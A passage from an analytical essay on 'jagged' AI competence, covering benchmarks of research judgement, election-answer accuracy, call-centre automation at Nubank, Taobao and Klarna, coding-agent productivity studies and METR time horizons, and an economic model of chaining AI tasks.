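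Models are also poor at judging research, which is a much harder task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether a model could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They had experienced researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The final test had 92 pairs where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Most others did little better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

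With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models. The human standard is also unreliable, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering. But the models did badly even on the pairs that people found clearest, so human disagreement doesn't explain their low scores.

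*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger test that used a different method, also found weak judgement. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blinded expert reviews, the AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Similarly, GPT-4 had made BCG consultants' recommendations more coherent but less often correct.

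*TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The results of *IdeaTaste* suggest that AI systems are weak in tactical taste. Chandra and colleagues report weaknesses in both. In their experience, agents that have to invent physics problems dwell on uninteresting details and are bad at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

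### What unevenness implies for the necessity premise

People's abilities tend to go together. An employer could safely assume that somebody who can do the spacetime calculation can also find a registration deadline on a state website. That assumption fails for AI. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92 percent of the physics problems, while Claude got a third of the voting questions wrong. The voting test may have used a different model or different settings, but the programmer Simon Willison found a similar contrast within one model. He asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and below its highest setting GPT-6 Astra still didn't reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the frame.

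AI systems, then, lack general competence in the ordinary sense. Yet they have done frontier mathematics and mastered an unfamiliar game, and critics who think these tasks require general competence have to explain how. ARC Prize built its tests to measure the gap between AI and general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after solving the games. It now says this is true only of brute-force methods, and that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules.

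ARC Prize also says that Astra met the test's standard for building causal world models without instructions. If so, the result undermines the critics' claim that AI lacks world models, at least in small closed environments, but it doesn't show that AI can do without them. It is also evidence that a system can build world models without general competence, because Astra is still unreliable at much simpler things. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent and points out that the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

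Marcus's explanation for the pattern would limit its economic importance. According to eWeek, he applauded Astra's mathematical results but warned that mathematics gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice material, while cancer research, military strategy and most real decisions do not. The weak results on research proposals fit this explanation, because nobody can quickly check whether a proposal is good. The voting errors don't fit it, because anyone can check a registration deadline on the state's website. The large differences between products suggest that the developer's effort, or the way a product searches for current information, matters more for voting questions than any missing mental ability.

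A small experiment illustrates how a system can acquire part of an ability. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a neural network was trained to predict the next in a series of boards of records. Accurate prediction required certain sums from the current board and a hidden setting that depended on earlier boards. Through this training, the network learned to compute the sums only approximately and unevenly, which explained some but not all of its prediction errors. Training much larger systems on a valuable task may likewise produce as much of the underlying ability as the task usually requires, leaving gaps in cases that were rare in training.

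This evidence refutes the narrowest version of the necessity premise, that particular achievements had to wait for general competence. It does not show that uneven abilities can be enough to transform the economy. Whether the broader version is true depends on whether the gaps in ability last and how much valuable work requires the missing abilities.

### A lasting obstacle or a moving boundary

One interpretation is that AI's abilities will stay uneven. Each new model will have some weaknesses, though different ones, and people will have to remain in most processes to catch the failures. Another is that AI will improve until the tasks it still does badly have little economic value, even if its abilities are as uneven as ever.

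*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives the first reading a theoretical basis. It models training as having limited resources for changing a network. If training concentrates on some abilities, the gains will be uneven, and other abilities will suffer unless they share enough structure with the favoured ones. That makes some unevenness very likely, but it doesn't imply that weak abilities stay weak, since a system can improve at everything at different rates.

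*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems and found something similar. The systems differed in overall level, but their abilities ranked in largely the same order. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest. Planning and simulating actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. These weaknesses resemble the world-model failures that critics describe. Their recurrence across systems supports the first reading, while the higher overall level of the best systems supports the second.

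More computing power doesn't always help, either. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that larger models sometimes do worse on particular tests and that extra reasoning can lower accuracy. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra with only its own notes scored 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning, 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. When OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. Changing the software around the model therefore removed most of the unevenness without changing the model's weights.

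Several old gaps have closed or narrowed, which favours the second reading. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, where the gap closed in about six months. In research physics, The Decoder reported that the best model scored 9.1 percent on the CritPt benchmark in late 2025. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* later put the top score at 31.4 percent. Astra solved 98 percent of a set of problems that Chandra and colleagues, who wrote them, think are on average more advanced than CritPt's. Flawed tests may explain some of the earlier weakness. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), and found faulty evaluations and scores close to the ceiling.

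OpenAI also reports that its models make up facts less often. According to Fortune (2026), the rate on the company's test fell from 9.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had first published 12.2 and 4.2 percent on the day of the announcement, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but both versions show a large fall.

Answers about elections have improved more slowly. In early 2024, election officials and researchers judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60 percent of those from three other models, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. PBS reported that chatbots at the time sent voters to polling places that didn't exist. By 2026, reported error rates were mostly between 14 and 36 percent. The 36 percent figure comes from a study that counted any factual error in answers about elections, covered in Bloomberg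 Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The studies asked different questions and defined errors differently, so they can't establish a rate of progress. States United's *AI and Elections* also found that accuracy was improving but answers remained incomplete and inconsistent.

Research judgement is the best evidence for a lasting obstacle, because some of the strongest models at other work still scored near chance on it in August 2026. But a low score at one date doesn't show that a gap will last, since ARC-AGI-3 scores were near zero six months before Astra's. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap in research judgement. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to overweight how directly each one answered it,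 which sounds correctable.

Two opposing biases make this record hard to interpret. Researchers design new tests around whatever AI currently fails at, and ARC Prize says its benchmarks have to advance as the models do. The list of known weaknesses will therefore look long at any date, however many earlier ones have disappeared. But the gaps known to have closed are mostly those with a clear score, which developers can train against. A weakness that nobody can measure could last for years without appearing in any results.

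The second reading also holds only if the remaining gaps have little economic value, which depends partly on how tasks fit together. A single gap can spoil a freelance project that the client needs complete, while a software firm can often give AI the steps it does well and have people do the rest. The value of the gaps also varies by country. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that office and knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. AI that could do all office work but little physical work would cover most American jobs but very few Mozambican ones.

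In theoretical physics, the work that still needs people may take few hours but be very valuable. Agents can now do in minutes or hours calculations that took an expert a day, but as of October 2026 they had not produced a notable breakthrough in the field, and Chandra and colleagues think people are still needed to choose the problems. How much such missing abilities matter is a more important question in AI research, because Patel expects systems without human-like learning to automate it. *TastyBench* treats research taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with good judgement wastes fewer experiments. On that view, an AI system with poor taste could still make progress by running more experiments, if it could recognise a good result and its developer could afford the computing.

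## Call centres: conversation without experience of the world

Unlike most problems in theoretical physics, a call to a bank or a phone company doesn't contain everything needed to resolve it, because the right answer depends on one customer's bill, parcel or broken router. An LLM has never handled any of these things, and its training text contains nothing about this customer. If AI needs grounding to do useful work, the lack of grounding should be obvious in customer support.

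### What the octopus argument predicts

Bender and Koller use the octopus to illustrate a more general argument. They distinguish the form of language (the marks and sounds) from its meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only form, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

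The thought experiment also explains why people might not notice. Before the bear appears, one islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, and the octopus replies with the kind of praise the other islander used to send. The inventor is satisfied because they know what a catapult is and read the message accordingly. The bear exposes the octopus because a useful reply now requires knowing what somebody can do with sticks, rather than what people usually write.

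Bender and Koller's argument suggests a forecast about call centres, though they made none themselves. A system trained on text should cope with greetings, apologies and questions that thousands of people have already answered in writing, such as how to reset a password. It should fail on questions whose answers depend on the current state of the world, such as why this month's bill has doubled, or why a router's lights are flashing in a pattern that no manual describes. Customers might not notice the failure at first, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

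A stronger version of the argument does not lead to this prediction. In the version of the thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the octopus's messages would have no intrinsic meaning even if they seemed sensible in every situation. If so, a system could answer every customer perfectly and still mean nothing by it. This may be true, but it wouldn't matter to a customer whose replacement card arrives on time, so it doesn't support the necessity premise.

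Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They think the octopus argument wrongly assumes that what a word refers to determines its meaning. They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to others in the same mind or system. Knowing that a model trained on text therefore doesn't settle whether it has meanings, and researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This reply suits call centres unusually well because "refund", "billing cycle" and "credit limit" name arrangements between people and companies. Somebody who knows how a refund relates to a payment, a price and a deadline knows most of what there is to know about refunds.

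Text seems to carry information about physical things too. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a simple linear transformation can closely match a language model's representations to those of a separately trained vision model. People also manage without a firm connection between words and things. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) gives the example of "bacteria", a word most people use with only a vague idea of what it applies to.

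But a model could not learn from any of this where one customer's card is. The octopus argument concerns general understanding, such as knowing what a card or a letterbox is, whereas customer support also requires particular facts. A new employee knows what a letterbox is but has to look up whose card is late.

### How a support system gets its facts

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe the support system at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. One of its AI agents deals with customers who ask where their new card is. The LLM follows a written routine that the bank adapted from the procedures it gives human staff:

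1. It greets the customer, whose identity the bank's software has already established.
2. It calls one tool (a program the model can run by sending a request) to fetch the customer's address and account details, and another to fetch the card's tracking status and expected delivery date.
3. It compares the card's status with the expected timeline.
4. If something looks wrong, it asks questions that depend on the type of address, for example whether the building has a concierge.
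5. If the card doesn't turn up, it offers a replacement, and a third tool orders it.

The engineers left little of this to the model. When an answer requires two databases, ordinary code combines the results, so the model can't query them in the wrong order. The model may confirm an outcome only after a tool explicitly reports success. If it repeats a request because the first attempt seemed to fail, the customer still gets only one card. When a case falls outside the routines, the system can't retrieve the data, or its confidence in a reply is low, it transfers the conversation and its full history to a person.

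These parts supply the link to the world that the octopus lacked. The bank's records connect the word "card" to the customer's physical card and its last known location. The tool's confirmation connects the promise of a replacement to an actual order. The customer supplies the perception by checking the letterbox or asking the concierge. The model still has to understand what the customer typed, but it doesn't need to have seen a card.

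A link to customer data helps only if the model uses it. When Nubank tried OpenAI's GPT-5 in place of the older GPT-4.1, GPT-5 answered customers without first looking up their data. GPT-4.1 had looked up the data without being told to, but GPT-5 needed an explicit rule, which solved the problem.

Nubank's tests give some idea of how much these connections contribute. The first version of the card agent could only search a library of help articles or transfer the customer to a person, so it was roughly like the octopus with a good library. Over ten later variants, the engineers added the routine, tools for tracking cards and retrieving customer data, a way to detect frustrated customers, and the power to reissue a card. In controlled tests with real customers, the share of card inquiries resolved without a person rose by 29 percentage points. The engineers also improved the instructions and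 changed the underlying model, so the connections don't account for all of the gain. But the final model had no more experience of the world than the first, unless its newer training counts as experience.

Gains in automation were much smaller for the other four agents. The share rose by 7.5 points for questions about credit limits, 4.8 for card management and 2.9 for overdue debt. It fell by 1.5 points for explanations of products, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary technical failures. They don't publish the share itself for any of the five agents.

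### How many contacts no longer need a person

Many companies first used LLMs to advise human agents. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines this arrangement at a large software company. The company's assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents were free to ignore. It was introduced in stages to more than 5,000 agents, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by an average of 14 percent, the figure Fortune reports, or 15 percent in the version of the paper published in 2025.

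Newer agents gained the most. The AI assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, so it could pass on some of their habits. This suggests that much of the skill of customer support can be learned from text. A similar experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that customers wrote shorter messages early in a chat when agents used AI suggestions, perhaps because the customers had less to explain. But a human agent took part in every conversation, so neither study can show how many conversations AI could handle alone.

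Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured this in a randomised experiment with 647 support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. Of these workers, 302 supervised an AI system that could conduct chats itself. An older chatbot had already handled some of the inquiries. Alibaba classified only 5.8 percent of the 680,676 chats that reached the workers that month as standardised enough for the AI.

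The AI handled 11,069 of these chats and finished 35 percent of them alone. In 44.1 percent, monitoring software called in the supervisor because the inquiry exceeded the AI's capabilities. In 8.6 percent it called because the customer seemed frustrated or sceptical, and in 12.3 percent the supervisor stepped in before the software called. If the AI had handled every eligible chat equally well, it would have finished about 2 percent of the total.

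Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same issue within seven days than customers in comparable chats with human agents. That is a fairly low standard, since 43 percent of all chats led to a repeat contact. The AI's chats were also 65 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

The AI of 2024 was far weaker than today's, so 35 percent is a poor guide to the present. There seems to be no comparable independent measurement for 2026, and companies' own figures are much higher but harder to interpret. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay later. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, though "handled" may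 not mean "resolved". CX Dive (2025) reported that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, and that the company said satisfaction had held steady.

In 2025 Klarna partly reversed course and began recruiting human support staff again. Sacra describes a plan to offer human help as a "VIP" service and test an "Uber-like" staffing model that adds people when demand rises. But Klarna kept expanding its AI assistant. In November 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The agent figures are estimates of workload, not counts of dismissals.

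Klarna's results for the end of 2025 reported that headcount had fallen by 49 percent since late 2022 while revenue had doubled, but these figures cover the whole company, not just customer support. In August 2026, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) still described the company as needing human experts for complicated cases. In 2026, Klarna therefore seems to use AI for routine support, which is most of the work, and people for the rest, some of it as a premium service.

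### Fewer call-centre workers, but more in the Philippines

Call centres are shrinking, but more slowly than they would if AI did two thirds of the work everywhere and demand stayed the same. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight showed a fall from a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

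The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office work. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general hiring slump doesn't explain this well. The timing is what we would expect if AI were the cause, though it doesn't prove that it was.

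Workers who leave call centres in those countries seldom move up. Of those who change jobs, 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The main counterexample is the Philippines, where contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist J.C. Punongbayan, who wrote the column, cautions that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The association has cut its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks this is partly because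 the original target was too ambitious.

Both sets of figures could be right, because work can move to the Philippines while the world total falls. AI may encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software translates between languages. Cuts abroad can also be hard to see from a client's accounts. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an offshore contract after introducing AI, eliminating hundreds of jobs without a formal layoff at the bank.

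### Grounding, authority or customers' preferences

Companies have a strong incentive to automate more. The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* estimates that a human agent costs $2 to $10 per call and predicts that AI agents will cost pennies. With a gap that large, companies must have a substantial reason to keep using human agents.

Missing grounding explains less of this than the octopus argument suggests. Once Nubank connected its card agent to the tracking system, the agent could answer the question that the argument implies it couldn't. Grounding probably matters more for unusual physical faults, where an agent who has used such a device can guess what a customer means by a poor description. But a human agent on the phone can't see the device either. The largest group of handovers at Taobao, inquiries that exceeded the AI's capabilities, could include both inquiries the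 AI misunderstood and ones for which it had no tool or procedure. Human supervisors who took over these chats matched the results of fully human service, though the chats took 19 percent longer.

Alibaba kept about 94 percent of chats away from the AI because they weren't standardised. Those cases need somebody who can work out what to do without a script, an ability closer to general competence or learning on the job than to grounding. Today's models are much better at this than those of 2024, so the share of chats an AI could attempt has almost certainly grown.

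Authority is a more persistent constraint. In early versions of Nubank's card agent, customers who needed a replacement card had to wait for a person. Letting the agent order replacements removed the handover in the most common kind of case. Nubank gives its agents less freedom in lending. They make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, and customers can contest outcomes through the bank's existing procedures. An AI agent can explain a credit limit, but a customer who wants an exception needs someone with permission to grant it. A better model doesn't remove this constraint until the bank, and sometimes its regulator, decides to trust it with that permission.

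Customers' lower satisfaction with AI is a drawback, but companies have still adopted it. Wang and colleagues think AI-only chats at Taobao got low ratings because of how the AI communicates, since problems seemed to get solved just as often. Alibaba extended the system to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended. At Nubank, four of the five AI agents scored within about one to ten points of expert human staff on customer satisfaction, although passing difficult customers to people inflates an AI's score.

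Preferences matter most once a conversation has gone wrong. When Taobao's software called in a supervisor because a customer was frustrated, the chat took 41 percent longer than a comparable chat handled by a person, repeat contacts rose by six percentage points, and the rating fell by 0.93 points. The supervisors also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. Those who stepped in before the software prompted them did better. Keeping customers happy therefore requires people who watch for trouble and step in early, and their time reduces the saving.

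Nubank's debt agent is a useful test of these explanations because it already has the relevant facts. It can identify an overdue loan, calculate the cost of different instalment plans and guide the customer through the options. The best-performing version raised the satisfaction score by 40 points, but the share of cases resolved without a person rose by only 2.9 points, and satisfaction remained 23.6 points below that of expert staff. Better access to records is unlikely to close that gap. Limits on the agent's authority and customers' wish to deal with a person are better explanations, though Nubank's figures don't separate their effects.

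## Software: long tasks without learning on the job

Customers see the mistakes that Nubank's debt agent makes, and the bank limits what the agent may decide. A programming agent can try something, see it fail and undo it before anyone notices, so software is a cleaner test of whether useful work requires continual learning. Patel also counts programming among the jobs where AI's inefficient learning matters.

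### What stands in for experience

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an LLM that works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the job is done. The model's weights generally stay fixed while it works, so it starts each session unfamiliar with the project.

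Several things make up for this. A programmer who has spent years on a project remembers which file handles payments, whereas an agent searches the code base for "payments" and reads what it finds. Programmers also keep a file of the project's conventions, the commands to run and the mistakes to avoid, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Automated tests run the code and compare the result with the right answer, so the agent can see whether a change has broken anything.

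The agent also gets a great deal of general practice before its release. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check solutions automatically, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. This training replaces much of what a programmer learns over a career, but nothing specific to one employer.

Patel complained that Claude Code reversed his optimisation, a mistake that notes or tests could have prevented. A programmer can record the reason for such a change in the project notes, or add a test that fails whenever the code gets slower. The test is safer because it works even if the model ignores the notes. But a person or the agent has to recognise that the lesson is worth recording, whereas a human colleague would probably have remembered it without being told to.

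### Developers who knew their projects well

If on-the-job learning matters, AI should help least where people have learned the most on the job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial under such conditions in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed AI, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

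The follow-up gives weak evidence that AI speeds developers up instead. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, and another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*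 (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across all the tasks and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

If the estimate for the returning developers is roughly right, AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up within about a year, even though it still lacked continual learning. The models and tools had improved, but the developers had also had another year to learn on the job what AI was good for, which may explain part of the change.

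METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everybody the same one. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it can't show how either group would have done without AI. It does suggest that better models alone can bring large gains to people working with AI.

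### Tasks that would take a newcomer a week

METR's best-known measurement is of how long a task AI agents can complete alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

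GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6 about twelve in early 2026 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By then METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR added much longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al. 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

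The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

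Equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally difficult for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was therefore a much greater achievement than going from three minutes to 30, which makes the steady doubling of time horizons past 30 minutes more impressive.

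METR compares AI with people who are new to a project. It designs its tasks to be self-contained, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background could finish in two hours. The measurement therefore hardly reflects an experienced employee's main advantage, which is knowing the project. The horizons show that a week of programming doesn't require continual learning when the files and instructions contain what a capable newcomer would need.

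Such a task still requires memory. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. An agent can keep that record in its working text or in a file without changing its weights, as in the ForkWorld experiment.

### Real projects and delivered results

Agents do worse on messier work. SWE-bench uses each project's own tests to check solutions to real software problems. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed these tests, citing poor code quality or broken conventions. New employees learn a project's conventions over their first few months. Written notes can cover many of these conventions, but only those somebody has thought to write down.

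The gap is much wider in figures from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI to calculate how long a task could be if the AI had to succeed 80 percent of the time. The limit was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, as Faisal reports. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

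Part of this gap could reflect missing on-the-job knowledge, as Patel would expect. But vague instructions and results that no test can grade would also widen it, and Naam's longer figures are extrapolations from general test scores. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's real work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

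The volume of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Claude Code alone accounted for about 4 percent of the changes saved to GitHub, the main host of public code, in early 2026, and the share inside the AI laboratories is almost certainly far higher. But AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and a programmer can split one change into five without accomplishing more.

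A better measure is how fast a laboratory's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its main conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

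Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, this is the most direct measurement of results so far, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI without continual learning can't have large effects on knowledge work.

This can be reconciled with Naam's short horizons. The two sets of figures come from different companies, and an agent that can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work may still speed up a project greatly if a programmer can assign such tasks all day, run several agents at once and check the results quickly. The programmer then supplies the knowledge of the project. The time saved depends on how often somebody has to stop and check the work.

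### How a chain takes over a step that AI does badly

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model that problem in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They treat a job as a fixed sequence of essential steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. A person can also give AI several consecutive steps, which they call an AI chain, and check only the last result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain.

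Suppose a programmer has to fix a bug in three steps: find the cause, choose a repair that suits the rest of the program, and write it. Each takes one hour by hand, and checking an AI's work takes half an hour. The AI succeeds 95 percent of the time at the first and last steps but only 40 percent at the middle one, where knowing the project matters.

The programmer has to check every attempt the AI makes, so the expected time the programmer spends on a step given to AI is the checking time divided by the AI's chance of success. For the middle step this is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 hours, so the programmer is better off doing it by hand. For each outer step it is about 0.53 hours. The usual advice is to assign each step to the programmer or the AI, whichever takes less of the programmer's time, and this leads to the second row of this table.

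| Arrangement | Expected hours of human time |
|---|---|
| The programmer does everything | 3 |
| AI does the outer steps separately; the programmer does the middle one | 0.5/0.95 + 1 + 0.5/0.95 ≈ 2.05 |
| AI does the first two steps as a chain, then the third separately | 0.5/0.38 + 0.5/0.95 ≈ 1.84 |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | 0.5/0.361 ≈ 1.39 |

The single chain succeeds only 36.1 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95), so the AI needs almost three attempts on average. It is still about a third cheaper than the second arrangement, because doing the middle step by hand takes an hour and also forces the programmer to check the first step separately. The AI therefore does the middle step even though the programmer is better at it. In an example with larger differences between the steps, Demirer and colleagues get a cost of 15.6 for the chain and 35.4 for giving each step to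 whoever does it better.

Automation can also arrive suddenly. If the AI's success rate on the middle step were 26 percent, the programmer should do that step by hand. At 28 percent, AI should do all three steps. This small improvement removes the last hands-on work, although the total time barely changes at that point and falls only as the AI improves further. Demirer and colleagues give an example of a two-step job in which they vary the general quality of AI from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI, and between 0.5 and about 0.92 it uses AI only for the easy step. Above 0.92 AI does both steps, even though at that threshold it succeeds at the hard step only about 40 percent of the time.

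This weakens the necessity premise in a way that a list of AI's deficits would not show. AI may take over a step that normally requires experience it lacks, because making repeated attempts and checking the result is cheaper than asking the experienced person.

The argument depends heavily on the final check. Demirer and colleagues assume that it costs the same however long the chain is, and that it finds every error. In the example, the chain stops being cheaper than the second arrangement once checking all three steps takes more than about 44 minutes instead of 30. The maintainers who rejected half of the working solutions found faults that the automated tests had missed, so somebody who knows the project's conventions still has to read the result.

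Repeating a failed attempt may not help, either. In the model, each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier failures, but METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure in the example were permanent, the programmer would have to return to working step by step after one failed chain. The average time would then be about 1.9 hours, compared with 2.1 for working step by step from the start, so the saving would shrink from a third to about a tenth. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, because they can read the error message from a failed test and try something different.

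### Evidence that neighbouring steps matter

If firms use AI in chains, the steps it performs should be next to each other. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in O\*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. They used records of conversations with Claude to identify which tasks people give to AI. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had recorded the sequence of steps.

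The steps done by AI clustered more than chance would explain, but the average chain was only 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Most chains were therefore single steps that a person presumably checked. The conversation data are from 2025, before agents could handle a week's work, so chains have probably lengthened since.

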